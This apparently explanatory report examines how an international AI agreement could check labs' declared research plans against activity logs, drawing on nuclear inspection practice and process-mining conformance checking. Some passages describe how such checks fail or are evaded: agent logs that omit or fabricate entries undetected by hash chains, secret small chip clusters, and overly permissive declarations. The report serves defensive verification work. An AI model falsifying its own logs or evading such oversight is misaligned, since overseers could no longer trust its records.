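# Checking declared AI research plans against logs of what AI labs did

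## Why purpose is hard to verify, and the proposal to declare research in advance

Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would prohibit certain kinds of AI research and leave the rest legal. Such an agreement would be hard to police because permitted and prohibited work can look alike in a lab's computer records. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. One proposal, which borrows from nuclear inspection, is that each AI lab would declare a research project before starting it, and an outside verifier would compare the declaration with logs of what the lab then ran.

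Suppose two labs fine-tune the same language model, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. Both use the same 200,000 programming exercises with correct, honestly tested solutions, and both train for ten days on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. The first lab wants to stop the model from faking test results when it cannot solve a problem, while the second wants the model to program better.

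An activity log is a time-stamped record of computing jobs, code changes and actions by people or AI agents. Here the two logs show the same code, data, ten days and final saved model, and differ only in the name of the lab. The results may also match, since a model trained on honest, correct solutions could well both cheat less and program better. The reason for the job has to be found outside the log, perhaps in a meeting or in what the lab does with the model a month later.

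Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove a small result that applies here. An auditor reads a fixed set of records and must call a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Suppose two possible histories leave identical records, but the claim is true in the first and false in the second. The auditor must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so an auditor who never errs must answer "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues had in mind claims such as "a person approves every external email", but the argument also applies to "this job served a permitted purpose", with the two labs as the two histories. The auditor could tell the labs apart only with a further record that differs between them, so better protection for the same log would not help.

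### Lines drawn by aim

A treaty can avoid judging purpose by restricting only what inspectors can count. Part of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this approach. The draft treaty would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs alone. But on the draft's assumptions about chip speed, eight H100s perform about 7 × 10²¹ operations in ten days, so neither of the two labs would need approval for its run.

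Much research fits under that threshold. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Peter Barnett's finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. Better algorithms make every permitted training run more productive, so the draft treaty also restricts research itself, which can't be checked by counting chips. Article VIII covers research that "would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This includes better methods for training general-purpose systems if they would significantly raise capabilities, but not work on medical diagnosis or industrial automation that doesn't advance general abilities.

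Strictly, this test concerns where research leads, not why researchers do it. In practice the two are hard to separate. An inspector who looks at a project in its first week can only forecast its effect, and Scher acknowledges that predicting the downstream effects of research is inherently difficult. The researchers' own aim is therefore one of the better clues. The exemption for applications also depends on what the research is "focused on", which is close to a test of purpose.

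The draft sorts borderline research into two classes: controlled research, which states must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. It calls both "restricted", but Scher's later paper uses that word only for research that an agreement prohibits, which is the more useful sense. The hard cases fall between the two classes. Article IX would place American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations, and gives as one example "projects difficult to distinguish from restricted research". Monitoring chips will not settle the matter either. If an agreement banned all new training, software might distinguish training from running a finished model by power draw and memory use. But Scher thinks most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce.

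### Declare, log, compare

If a log cannot supply the reason, the lab can state it beforehand, together with enough detail for the statement to turn out false. The scheme would go like this:

1. Before work starts, the lab files a declaration with the verifier. It sets out what the project will do, with what resources, and why. If the plan changes, the lab files an amendment.
2. While the work goes on, the lab keeps an activity log.
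3. The verifier compares the two and notes each discrepancy, meaning a difference between what the lab declared and what the records or an inspection show.
4. The verifier asks the lab to explain the discrepancies. Many will presumably have dull explanations.
5. Where an explanation fails, inspectors go in, read the code, examine the machines and talk to the staff.

The first of the two labs declares a repair, naming the fault, the training data, the chips, the test that will show whether the fault has gone, and what will happen to the model afterwards. The second lab can declare its real aim and risk a refusal, or it can copy the first lab's declaration word for word. Copying commits it to carrying out the whole plan. If it then runs twenty programming benchmarks and never tests for faked results, the verifier can see that it departed from the plan without judging its motives. The verifier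 cannot detect a lab that carries out the whole repair and simply enjoys having the stronger model.

Nuclear inspectors already compare a plant's declared design with the plant itself, which they call design information verification (DIV). They don't have to prove that a state was building a bomb to find that it diverted nuclear material. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (2022), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, defines diversion under its comprehensive agreements as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown". According to the glossary, a discrepancy that nobody can attribute to an innocent cause may also lead inspectors to determine that declared material is missing. An AI agreement could in principle treat unexplained computing work the same way, though the analogy is loose because a research project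 can't be weighed like uranium.

### What a log can leave out

The comparison is only as reliable as the log. Two techniques make a log harder to tamper with. A digital signature ties each entry to whoever vouches for it, and a hash chain ties the entries to one another. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, gives every entry a sequence number and a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain. An operator with enough access can still rewrite the entire log, and outsiders will detect this only if someone other than the operator holds a copy of the latest fingerprint.

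Neither technique reveals an event that nobody logged. Zhao and colleagues give a teaching example in which an AI agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway, run by other people, shows four from the same account. The log's three entries may all be true. Zhao and colleagues also report an experiment in which Dai's team planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Tamper evidence therefore does not remove the need to trust an operator who runs the log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also concludes.

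Nuclear inspectors call this the difference between correctness and completeness, and it applies to declarations as well as to logs. A declaration is correct if what the lab declared is true, and complete if the lab declared everything it had to. The IAEA (2013) told its governing board, in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level*, that it has the right and the obligation to verify both. Completeness became a higher priority for the agency in the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were found at undeclared places in some states. Safeguards at the time concentrated on declared places.

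For AI research, checking that a declaration is complete is much harder than checking that it is truthful. A lab could describe forty projects truthfully and run a forty-first on machines the verifier doesn't know about. Scher ranks secret data centres as the most difficult challenge in the field, and considers clusters of around eight H100s small enough to be effectively undetectable. The draft treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored, since it lets chips stay outside declared facilities in groups with up to sixteen H100s' worth of capacity. By Barnett's figure, around half of the innovations in those two models could have come from such clusters. The research would still be illegal, but the logs of declared data centres would contain no trace of it.

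### The parts that exist in print

Nobody appears to have piloted the scheme, and as of December 2026 there is no full published design for it. Different people have proposed parts of it, for somewhat different reasons.

Scher's paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower rewards and sting operations to limits on which models a chip may run. Two of them cover the first steps of the scheme. The first, "pre-registration and review of controlled research plans", would have organisations and researchers likely to stray into restricted work submit their plans to the verification authorities, possibly for automated screening. The second, "recordkeeping and disclosure on request", would have organisations keep auditable records, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and give inspectors a selection on request.

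Scher lists pre-registration and recordkeeping separately and does not propose checking one against the other. Scher ranks each group of mechanisms by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. Among the twelve for declared organisations, pre-registration comes seventh and recordkeeping tenth, while automated code review and full-time auditors take the first two places. The low rankings seem reasonable, since pre-registration mainly stops labs from doing restricted research by accident (though it may also take away some excuses), and records on request are weaker evidence than having an auditor on site. The case for combining the two mechanisms depends on a plan and a log being more useful together than apart, which is an inference nobody has yet tested.

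The draft treaty has further provisions that a declaration system could use, mostly for large training runs. Under Article IV, a state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The treaty's technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and the developer reports each change when making it. This is very nearly a system of declarations and amendments. Under Article VII, the technical body may use methods that include declarations by data-centre operators of what their chips are doing and reruns of some declared jobs to see whether the results agree. Article X provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to twenty a year in any one country. These inspections need consensus on a council that initially consists of the United States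 and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

Article IV requires a report to include a run's code, data and computing power, but not the reason for the run. It requires no report for runs below 10²² FLOP, where the two labs were working.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts, in model development and computing hardware, to 24 tools that the nuclear agency uses. Krawec discusses three in full. A public database of open-source information about AI projects is rated highly feasible because it needs no one's consent. Voluntary reporting by developers is rated medium. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware is rated low because it requires a central body with the power to demand one, and compulsory research declarations would require such a body too. Krawec credits the agency's success to checking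 what a state declares against what the agency's inspectors collect and against outside sources such as trade data and satellite images. By that standard, a declaration and a log that both come from the lab count as a single source, even if they agree.

Declaring research in advance would also burden researchers, even if it worked. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, and all those working near the line between permitted and prohibited research would have to write down their plans and report every change. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review research plans in advance, but slowly; Scher expects automated review to be much quicker. Secrecy may be a larger problem, because a useful declaration describes a lab's unpublished ideas. The draft treaty includes promises to protect commercial secrets, but it also requires its technical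 body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Scher also warns that governments could use mechanisms like these for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. It remains to be seen whether declarations would really let inspectors look for discrepancies instead of judging purpose, and how much they would burden honest labs.

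## How nuclear inspectors check a declared design against the building

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear work, must send the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant. Inspectors then visit to check the plant against that design, a routine process called design information verification. They check where the plant is, what it does and how much uranium or plutonium it can handle, and they return to see whether anyone has altered it without telling the IAEA.

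*Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification* (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009) describes how inspectors check designs in practice. Many workshop participants had been IAEA inspectors or had worked alongside them. The US Department of Energy, which sponsored the workshop, wanted advice on what equipment and training to pay for, so the report focuses on problems that money might fix.

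### From the questionnaire to the yearly visit

The process starts when the plant's operator fills in a design information questionnaire, which the national nuclear authority sends to the agency. The questionnaire covers the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the route nuclear material takes through the plant, and how the operator will account for that material. If the design changes, the state sends an addendum.

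The British form for reactors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Research and Power Reactors Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), has 59 questions. Question 6 consists of the word "purpose" and a blank box. Most of the others concern things an inspector could go and look at, such as the dimensions of the fuel assemblies, the refuelling machines and the accuracy of the measuring instruments. An operator could easily give a false purpose, but would then have to make the rest of the form and the reactor itself consistent with it.

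Inspectors first review the questionnaire on paper. They compare the answers with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and even magazine articles to find errors and gaps, and send any questions back through the national authority. They also use the design to plan where to measure material as it moves and where to put cameras and seals.

The IAEA officer responsible for the plant then writes a verification plan for each phase of its life, from before construction to decommissioning. The agency's manual lists sixteen kinds of activity to choose from, including checks on the general building design, the flow of material, operating records, and whether the plant is running when it should not be.

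The paper examination also produces an essential equipment list, which the IAEA's glossary describes as a plant-specific list of the equipment, systems and structures the plant needs to operate. It covers whatever could affect the plant's function, capabilities or stock of material. Later inspectors can compare the plant against this list. A new pipe between two process vessels might matter a great deal, unlike a new office partition.

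On the first visits, inspectors confirm the location, sometimes with satellite images, and measure the building with tapes and laser distance meters. They compare its footprint with those of similar plants to roughly estimate its capacity. They count and measure the main equipment, and follow the paths material takes into, through and out of the building. They pay attention to corridors, basements, pipe trenches and mezzanines, because an operator could use these to extend the process area without declaring it. Durst and colleagues say that, despite the forms and plans, the work relies heavily on the individual inspector's training and experience.

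After that, inspectors repeat the check at least once a year, usually when they verify the plant's stock of nuclear material. On each repeat visit, they deliberately pick only a limited number of the plan's objectives, and they build up their knowledge of the plant over the years. A change in capacity can trigger an extra check. The agency keeps the right to return until it has verified that the plant is decommissioned.

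### Rokkasho, from the excavation up

Inspectors have applied this procedure about as thoroughly at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan as anywhere. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel, so inspectors care about every pipe. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, the operator, began discussing the plant with the IAEA in the late 1980s, and inspectors began examining the drawings in the mid-1990s at the company's Tokyo office. The drawings stayed on a computer inside an enclosure under separate seals from the Japanese authorities and the IAEA.

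Builders broke ground in 1996. Inspectors checked the depth of the excavations before anyone poured the basements, because many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels and an undeclared fifth would have been hard to find later. Inspectors visited about every three months at first, then every month once the builders were installing vessels and piping. They used tape measures, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads, which worked reasonably well while they were mainly interested in walls, floors and possible removal routes.

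From 2002 inspectors had a laser scanner, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had adapted for the purpose. It maps a room in three dimensions to within about a millimetre, usually in less than five minutes. When inspectors scan the same room again, the software highlights anything that has changed. Durst and colleagues are enthusiastic about the scanner but list its limits. Solid objects blocked the beam, so the scanner could not show the inside of a vessel or a concrete wall. Construction went on around the clock, so scaffolding and tarpaulins were often in the way. Inspectors had to take several scans of a crowded room and note exactly where the scanner had stood, or the scans were very hard to fit together.

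The software could compare a room with an earlier scan of the same room, but not with the declaration. An inspector had to compare the scan with the electrical, mechanical, structural and piping drawings, which many inspectors had not been trained to read. The workshop's first recommendation, ahead of any new scanner, was a course in reading blueprints, estimated to cost $100,000. The agency also had too few inspectors who could use the scanner. About 40 of its 250 inspectors had learned how, and perhaps ten of those had since left.

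The scans also created a secrecy problem because they were almost as detailed as photographs and showed proprietary parts of the design. The operator and the Japanese authorities watched to make sure no inspector took a hard disk back to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, so inspectors did all the analysis in an office at the plant. Durst and colleagues thought such worries might keep the scanner out of other plants.

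Some checks were only practical before the plant started up. Inspectors watched the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, calibrate the process vessels, which establishes how an instrument reading relates to the volume of liquid inside. Radioactive material makes the vessels hard to reach later, so the first calibration is the basis for all later accounting. The agency was able to attend largely because the company wanted it there. The company set up a team to work with the inspectors and placed one of its experts at the agency's headquarters. The effort took about ten years.

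### The 1992 rule and the plant at Fordow

Inspectors could examine Rokkasho's foundations because Japan had declared the plant before anyone dug them. The IAEA's original timing rule required a state to send preliminary design information only 180 days before nuclear material first entered a new plant, when the plant could already be nearly complete.

In 1992 the agency's board approved an earlier deadline for preliminary design information, known as modified Code 3.1 after its place in the arrangements attached to a safeguards agreement. A state must send this information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and add detail as the design develops. The rule also covers changes to existing plants, as Rauf explains in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*.

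Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 and stopped applying it in March 2007. The agency held that Iran was still bound by it, and Iran disagreed. The dispute became much more serious on 21 September 2009, when Iran wrote to the agency that it was building a new uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs depend on. Four days after the letter, the United States, the United Kingdom and France revealed the plant to the public, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009).

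Iran said its atomic energy organisation had received the site in the second half of 2007 and would open the plant in 2011. Its declaration in September 2009 was well before the deadline under the old 180-day rule, but about two years late under the new rule, even by Iran's own dates. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) held that the new rule applied.

On 26 and 27 October, inspectors checked the Fordow plant against the design Iran had submitted. Iran let them into every part of the plant, where they photographed the piping, took environmental samples and assessed the layout and capacity. Construction was at an advanced stage, and the plant had room for sixteen cascades, or linked groups, of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, though Iran had not yet installed any. The agency confirmed that the plant matched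 the submitted design.

The declaration passed the check, but the agency still had questions about the plant's purpose and how it fitted into Iran's nuclear programme. Iran said it wanted a backup site in case someone attacked its main enrichment plant at Natanz. But satellite images showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and some member states alleged that design work had begun in 2006. The 2006 date mattered because Iran was still applying the new rule then. The agency asked to meet the project manager and the designers, and to see the original drawings. It also reported that the late declaration had lowered its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants.

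Iran agreed in the 2015 nuclear deal to apply the rule in full, but it stopped again on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement in force that does not apply the rule. Iran has given the agency no early design information for several reactors it has publicly announced. The EU maintains that the rule "cannot unilaterally be suspended". In September 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States complained to the agency's board that Iran was developing new facilities without applying the rule (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

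Inspectors can learn little from a declaration if they cannot visit the site, as a newer case shows. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the visit never happened. In early February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally and practically impossible. Later that month the agency offered to do at least the paper examination, in Tehran if the site was too difficult. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), by November the agency had still not seen the design and did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

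### Diversion without a motive

The agency's questions about Fordow's purpose went beyond what its inspectors normally have to determine. Under a comprehensive agreement, diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown", so a state with an innocent explanation for missing plutonium has a strong incentive to give that explanation.

The IAEA also has an older kind of agreement that covers only particular items, such as one reactor and its fuel. For these agreements, it defines diversion as using the material for weapons or another military purpose, and does not mention unknown purposes. Read literally, that definition would require inspectors to find out where the material went and for what purpose.

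The agency treats misuse of a plant in much the same way. Under a comprehensive agreement, misuse means producing, processing or using nuclear material at a declared plant without declaring it. The glossary's example is an operator who puts undeclared uranium into a reactor, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and takes it out. This counts as misuse whatever the operator wanted the plutonium for.

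To decide where to concentrate their effort, the agency's staff work out the routes by which a state could technically obtain enough material for a bomb. For example, it could divert used fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal somewhere else. The agency calls this work acquisition path analysis and specifies that it, too, involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of the paths, so a friendly government with a reprocessing plant also has such paths.

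The safeguards system still takes some account of purpose. A state may, for example, take material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor if it makes an arrangement with the agency and undertakes not to use the material for weapons. The agency's manual also expects a design check to give assurance that a plant "has been designed for its declared purpose", but here purpose means something close to function. Inspectors can test whether a plant's design suits it to enriching uranium to 5 per cent, which was the function Iran declared for Fordow. Measuring the plant would not have shown them why Iran wanted a second such plant in a fortified site.

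An AI agreement could use the same distinction. A verifier could check whether a project is set up to do what the lab declared, without considering why the lab wanted it done. How well this would work depends on how similar a research project is to a nuclear plant, and they differ in several respects.

### How far a research plan resembles a plant

A large reprocessing or enrichment plant can take ten years or more to build, so inspectors who visit monthly see most of what happens. The two labs' ten-day fine-tuning runs could start and finish between visits. Researchers may also change their plans every week as results come in. A lab with forty projects could then have to send the verifier about 2,000 amendments a year, and it would be hard to tell which ones mattered.

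Durst and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator can sometimes expand a plant's capacity at very short notice, and must declare the change in advance. For plants that make reactor fuel, the agency has an approach much better suited to fast-moving work. The operator files operating data in near real time, called mailbox declarations, and inspectors visit at random and at short notice. Because the operator has already filed the figures, it can't change them when it hears that inspectors are coming. This seems a better model for AI research than the yearly design check, although somebody would still have to read the filings.

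A bigger difficulty is that AI chips hardly limit what kind of work a lab can do with them. Comparing a nuclear plant with its drawings is informative because pipes and vessels limit what the plant can do. A vessel holds only so much liquid, and sending the liquid somewhere new takes a new pipe, which a second scan may well reveal. But the same eight H100s can train a model not to fake test results on Monday, train it to program better on Tuesday and answer customers' questions on Wednesday, without any recabling. An inspector who found every chip where the lab had declared it would know roughly how much computing the lab could do, but almost nothing about what kind.

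Nuclear plants have some of this flexibility too. Iran told the IAEA that it could refit Fordow with more advanced centrifuges. A plant that has declared enrichment of up to 5 per cent may be able to go higher, so the agency's approach for such plants includes unannounced access to the cascade halls, where inspectors can take samples. At Natanz, samples the agency reported in 2009 showed enrichment of up to 4.4 per cent, within the declared limit of less than 5. Where the equipment could exceed what was declared, inspectors measure what the plant is actually doing. Nearly all checks on general-purpose chips would have to measure what the chips are doing in the same way. An AI counterpart to the essential equipment list would have to name code, data and tests as well as machines.

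The third difference is that inspectors can weigh nuclear material. Between November 2008 and October 2009, instruments at Natanz recorded 10,412 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, going into the machines. They recorded 814 kilograms of enriched product and 9,080 kilograms of leftovers coming out, which left 518 kilograms unaccounted for. The agency attributed this mainly to gas held up in the plant's cold traps, and judged the amount "not inconsistent" with the declared design information.

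The agency also estimates that someone might be able to make a bomb if roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope in highly enriched uranium, went missing. Because its analysts know how accurate their measurements are, they can choose a false alarm rate in advance, typically around 1 per cent.

AI research has no comparable unit. A verifier can count chip-hours, but these measure effort, and Barnett's finding that many innovations needed little computing suggests that a small unexplained amount could matter a great deal. Nobody knows how many chip-hours amount to a dangerous advance, or how often an honest lab would show a gap of a given size. Research results, unlike plutonium, can also be copied, so a lab can carry out a permitted project exactly as declared and use what it learned in a prohibited one without anything going missing. A rule about "purposes unknown"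 could work for unexplained chip time, but it would not cover knowledge that a lab reused.

### What still carries over

A rule much like the 1992 one could require a lab to declare a project when it decides to start, while the verifier can still ask questions and save a copy of the model from before training. Like the vessel calibrations at Rokkasho, that copy might be impossible to get later. But the date of the decision would be harder to establish than for a nuclear plant. The agency and Iran disagreed about the chronology at Fordow even though there were satellite images of building work, and a research project may begin with just a conversation. It would probably be safer to tie the deadline to something that leaves a record, such as a lab's first request for computing time.

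Rokkasho also offers a way to protect secrets that doesn't depend on much trust. The verifier's staff could read code and logs on sealed machines at the lab and take away only their findings, as inspectors did with the scans. This would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it, because outsiders would still read the lab's unpublished ideas. The arrangement would be pointless if the staff couldn't understand what they read. The IAEA had a scanner accurate to a millimetre before many of its inspectors could read the drawings. A verifier for AI research could easily end up with a similar problem, having complete logs but too few people able to tell an ordinary change of plan from a suspicious one.

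## How a research declaration would be matched to activity logs

Software could do some of the sorting that would overload a verifier's staff. Companies already have programs that compare a prescribed procedure, such as the steps for handling a reimbursement request, with a log of what employees did. The procedure must be precise enough to compare with the log, so a lab's declaration would have to contain much more than a paragraph about its aims.

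### What a lab would declare

No published standard lists the contents of a research declaration. The fields below are reconstructed from nuclear design questionnaires and records software teams commonly keep, such as job schedules and code histories. The sample entries are for the lab that wants to stop its model from faking test results.

| Field | Sample entry | What the verifier could compare it with |
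|---|---|---|
| Question and purpose | Does training on honest solutions stop the model from faking test results? | No single record |
| Models and data | One named model; 200,000 programming exercises | Fingerprints of the files each job loaded |
| People and AI agents | Four researchers, two coding agents | Accounts that started jobs or changed code |
| Steps | Save a copy of the model, load the exercises, fine-tune, test for faked results, compare with the saved copy, archive | The order of logged jobs |
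| Ceiling on chip time | 2,200 H100-hours | The scheduler's totals |
| Expected outputs | One fine-tuned model, one test report | Saved files |
| End date | Three weeks after the start | Date of the last job |
| Critical resources | No stronger model, no automatic scoring of programming skill during training, no more than eight chips at once | Any appearance in the log |

The training run itself takes 1,920 H100-hours (eight chips for ten days), so the ceiling leaves some room for tests.

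The last row, modelled on the nuclear inspectors' essential equipment list, covers the few resources that would change what the project could achieve. For example, if the lab brought in a stronger model to write new training answers, the repair could become a way of copying that model's skills. The verifier should probably write this list, since a lab with something to hide would be tempted to leave out the resource it meant to use.

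*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that a description of a business process can cover: the order of activities, who carries them out, the data they use and produce, and their time limits. The declaration covers all four. It also states a purpose, which a verifier can check only through the steps that should follow from it. *Purpose Control* (2011) takes a similar approach in data protection, where the law requires companies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes. Its framework connects the intended purpose of the data to the organisation's business model and then checks for infringements.

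### Lining up the plan and the log

Conformance checking compares a log with a prescribed process. It is part of process mining, the analysis of event logs from organisations. Rehse and colleagues report that few organisations use conformance checking, partly because many have no written process to compare with their logs. For an AI lab, the research declaration would serve as the written process.

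*Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, describes the leading method, alignment. An alignment is a two-column list, with the declared steps in order in one column and the logged steps in order in the other. A row may have a gap in one column but not both, and it can't pair two different steps. A row where the columns agree has no penalty, and a row with a gap has a penalty of 1. Most plans and logs can be lined up in many ways, so the software looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

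Suppose the lab declared the six steps in the table above and its log also has six, but the lab skipped the test for faked results and ran undeclared programming benchmarks.

| Declared | Logged | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Save a copy of the model | Save a copy of the model | 0 |
| Load the exercises | Load the exercises | 0 |
| Fine-tune | Fine-tune | 0 |
| Test for faked results | (gap) | 1 |
| (gap) | Run programming benchmarks | 1 |
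| Compare with the saved copy | Compare with the saved copy | 0 |
| Archive | Archive | 0 |

The total cost is 2. In the worst case nothing would match, and all six declared steps and all six logged steps would cost 1 each, which makes 12. Fitness is a score from 0 to 1 that puts the actual cost in proportion to the worst:

fitness = 1 − (cost ÷ worst possible cost) = 1 − 2/12 ≈ 0.83

A lab that skipped the one test its project was about could still get a high fitness score, because most steps in any procedure are routine. In an example from Van der Aalst and colleagues with 1,391 reimbursement requests, a process description that allowed only one path scored 0.8, even though fewer than a third of the requests had followed that path.

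Weighting steps by importance helps a little. Skipping a payment can carry a larger penalty than skipping a minor check. If skipping the test for faked results carried a penalty of 5 instead of 1, the total penalty would rise to 6 and the worst case to 16, so fitness would fall to about 0.63. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) scores AI agents against weighted rules about which software tools to use and in what order. It acknowledges that its formal method doesn't determine the weights and that they strongly affect the score. A lab and a verifier would have to agree on weights when the lab files its declaration, because afterwards each would know which weights suited it. Even then, the list of unmatched steps would be more useful to an inspector than the score.

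The score also depends on how finely the log divides the work. If the lab ran twenty benchmarks and the log lists each one separately, the cost is 21 out of a possible 31 and fitness drops to 0.32, even though the lab did the same work. The method assumes that someone has already given matching labels to the steps in the plan and the log, and for an AI lab this may be the hardest part. Its raw records are likely to be commands, file loads and code changes, with no entry called "test for faked results". *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats structuring agents' raw records as a separate task from recording and analysis.

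Language models can translate a plan from ordinary prose into a form that software can check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, reports that GPT-5 scored 96.3 per cent at classifying whether plans conformed to their specifications, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But nobody had verified that the formal versions meant the same as the originals. It would be safer for the lab to check and sign the machine-readable version, so that it couldn't later blame the translation for a mismatch.

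Where a label is doubtful, the verifier can report a range of scores. *Mining Uncertain Event Data in Process Mining* (2019) describes a search for the lowest and highest scores an uncertain log could have. Suppose one logged job in the example could have been either the test for faked results or the benchmarks. Fitness is 1 if it was the test and 0.83 if it was the benchmarks. An inspector would then know that this one job accounts for the whole difference, and could ask about it.

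### Declarations that allow too much

A lab can get a perfect fitness score with a declaration that rules out almost nothing. Suppose it declares that it may do any of seven kinds of work (the six steps and benchmarking) in any order and as often as it likes. Every log made up only of those activities then fits. Process miners call such a declaration a flower model, and a verifier needs a second score to detect it.

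Precision is low when a plan allows much that never happened. For each step in the log, the version used by van der Aalst and colleagues divides the number of different activities observed at that point by the number the plan allowed, then averages the results. The lab that declared seven kinds of work in any order did one thing at each point where it could have done seven, so its precision is 1/7, or 0.14, with a fitness of 1. The exact six-step plan has a precision of 1 and a fitness of 0.83. When a log doesn't fit the plan, the software calculates precision on the closest sequence the plan allows. In the reimbursement example, an overly permissive description and a good one both had a fitness of 1, but their precision scores were 0.41 and 0.97.

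Precision is a less reliable measure than fitness. In *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining*, Tax, Lu and colleagues (2017) set out five modest requirements for a precision measure and found that no existing measure met them consistently. In one of their examples, a popular measure gave 0.33 to one diagram that allowed everything and 0.52 to another that also allowed everything. A stricter diagram, which had to begin with a particular step, got 0.44. With a measure like that, a lab could make its declaration look narrower by redrawing the diagram without changing what it allows.

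High precision is also harder to achieve in research, because a lab usually runs a project only once. A company handles thousands of reimbursement requests, so its log eventually shows most of the paths that the process allows. If a lab's six-step plan includes one genuine fork, such as "if the fault remains, train again, otherwise go on to the comparison", the lab takes only one branch and the plan's precision drops to 0.92. More forks would lower it further, so a verifier that demanded high precision would penalise labs for planning for different outcomes.

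It may be better to judge a declaration's breadth when the lab files it. The verifier could keep a collection of sample logs from restricted projects and count how many would match the declaration. Nobody has built such a collection for AI research, and the samples would themselves be sensitive. Some kinds of breadth are easier to spot, such as a ceiling of 20,000 chip-hours for a job that needs about 2,000, which is too high whatever steps the lab declares.

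### Which project a job belongs to

Aligning a declaration with a log requires a log of one project, but a lab's computers produce a single stream of jobs from all its projects. The simplest solution is for the researcher or agent to enter a project number when submitting each job. Any job without a number would immediately count as a discrepancy. If labs could add numbers later, they could move awkward jobs into whichever project had the loosest declaration.

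Some jobs belong to several projects, such as one that cleans a dataset used by three teams or evaluates models from five projects. Adams and van der Aalst (2021) discuss this problem in *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining*, using an airport log. Loading cargo is an event in the history of the plane and of each bag, and an analyst who follows only the plane misses what happened to the bags. Their method lets an event belong to several histories and traces which earlier events it depended on. A verifier would want the same for AI models. If a project on medical diagnosis trains a model and a programming project starts using it a month later, the histories of both projects should include the transfer.

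Jobs shared between projects also need a rule for dividing their chip time, or a lab could count the same hours toward two projects, or toward none. The shares for each job should add up to its total chip time.

A project number is the lab's own claim about a job, so someone has to test it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about rival states checking each other's AI data centres, describes a design in which the operator writes a manifest linking stretches of recorded network traffic to particular items, such as the answer to one user's request. The verifier picks parts of the record at random, and a secure system inside the data centre checks them against the manifest. The manifest could also include project numbers, but it is much easier to tell from recorded traffic what a job computed than which project it was for.

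### Amendments

Plans change, so the software has to compare the log with the right version of the plan. Nobody has written amendment rules for AI research, so the ones described here are also inferred, mostly from the nuclear rules on design changes and the draft treaty's pre-approved changes to training runs.

A lab should file an amendment before it starts the work it covers. Otherwise, it could rewrite its plans to fit the log. The verifier would time-stamp each filing, and the software would compare each job with the version of the plan in force when the job began. A late amendment could help explain a discrepancy, but it wouldn't remove it from the record.

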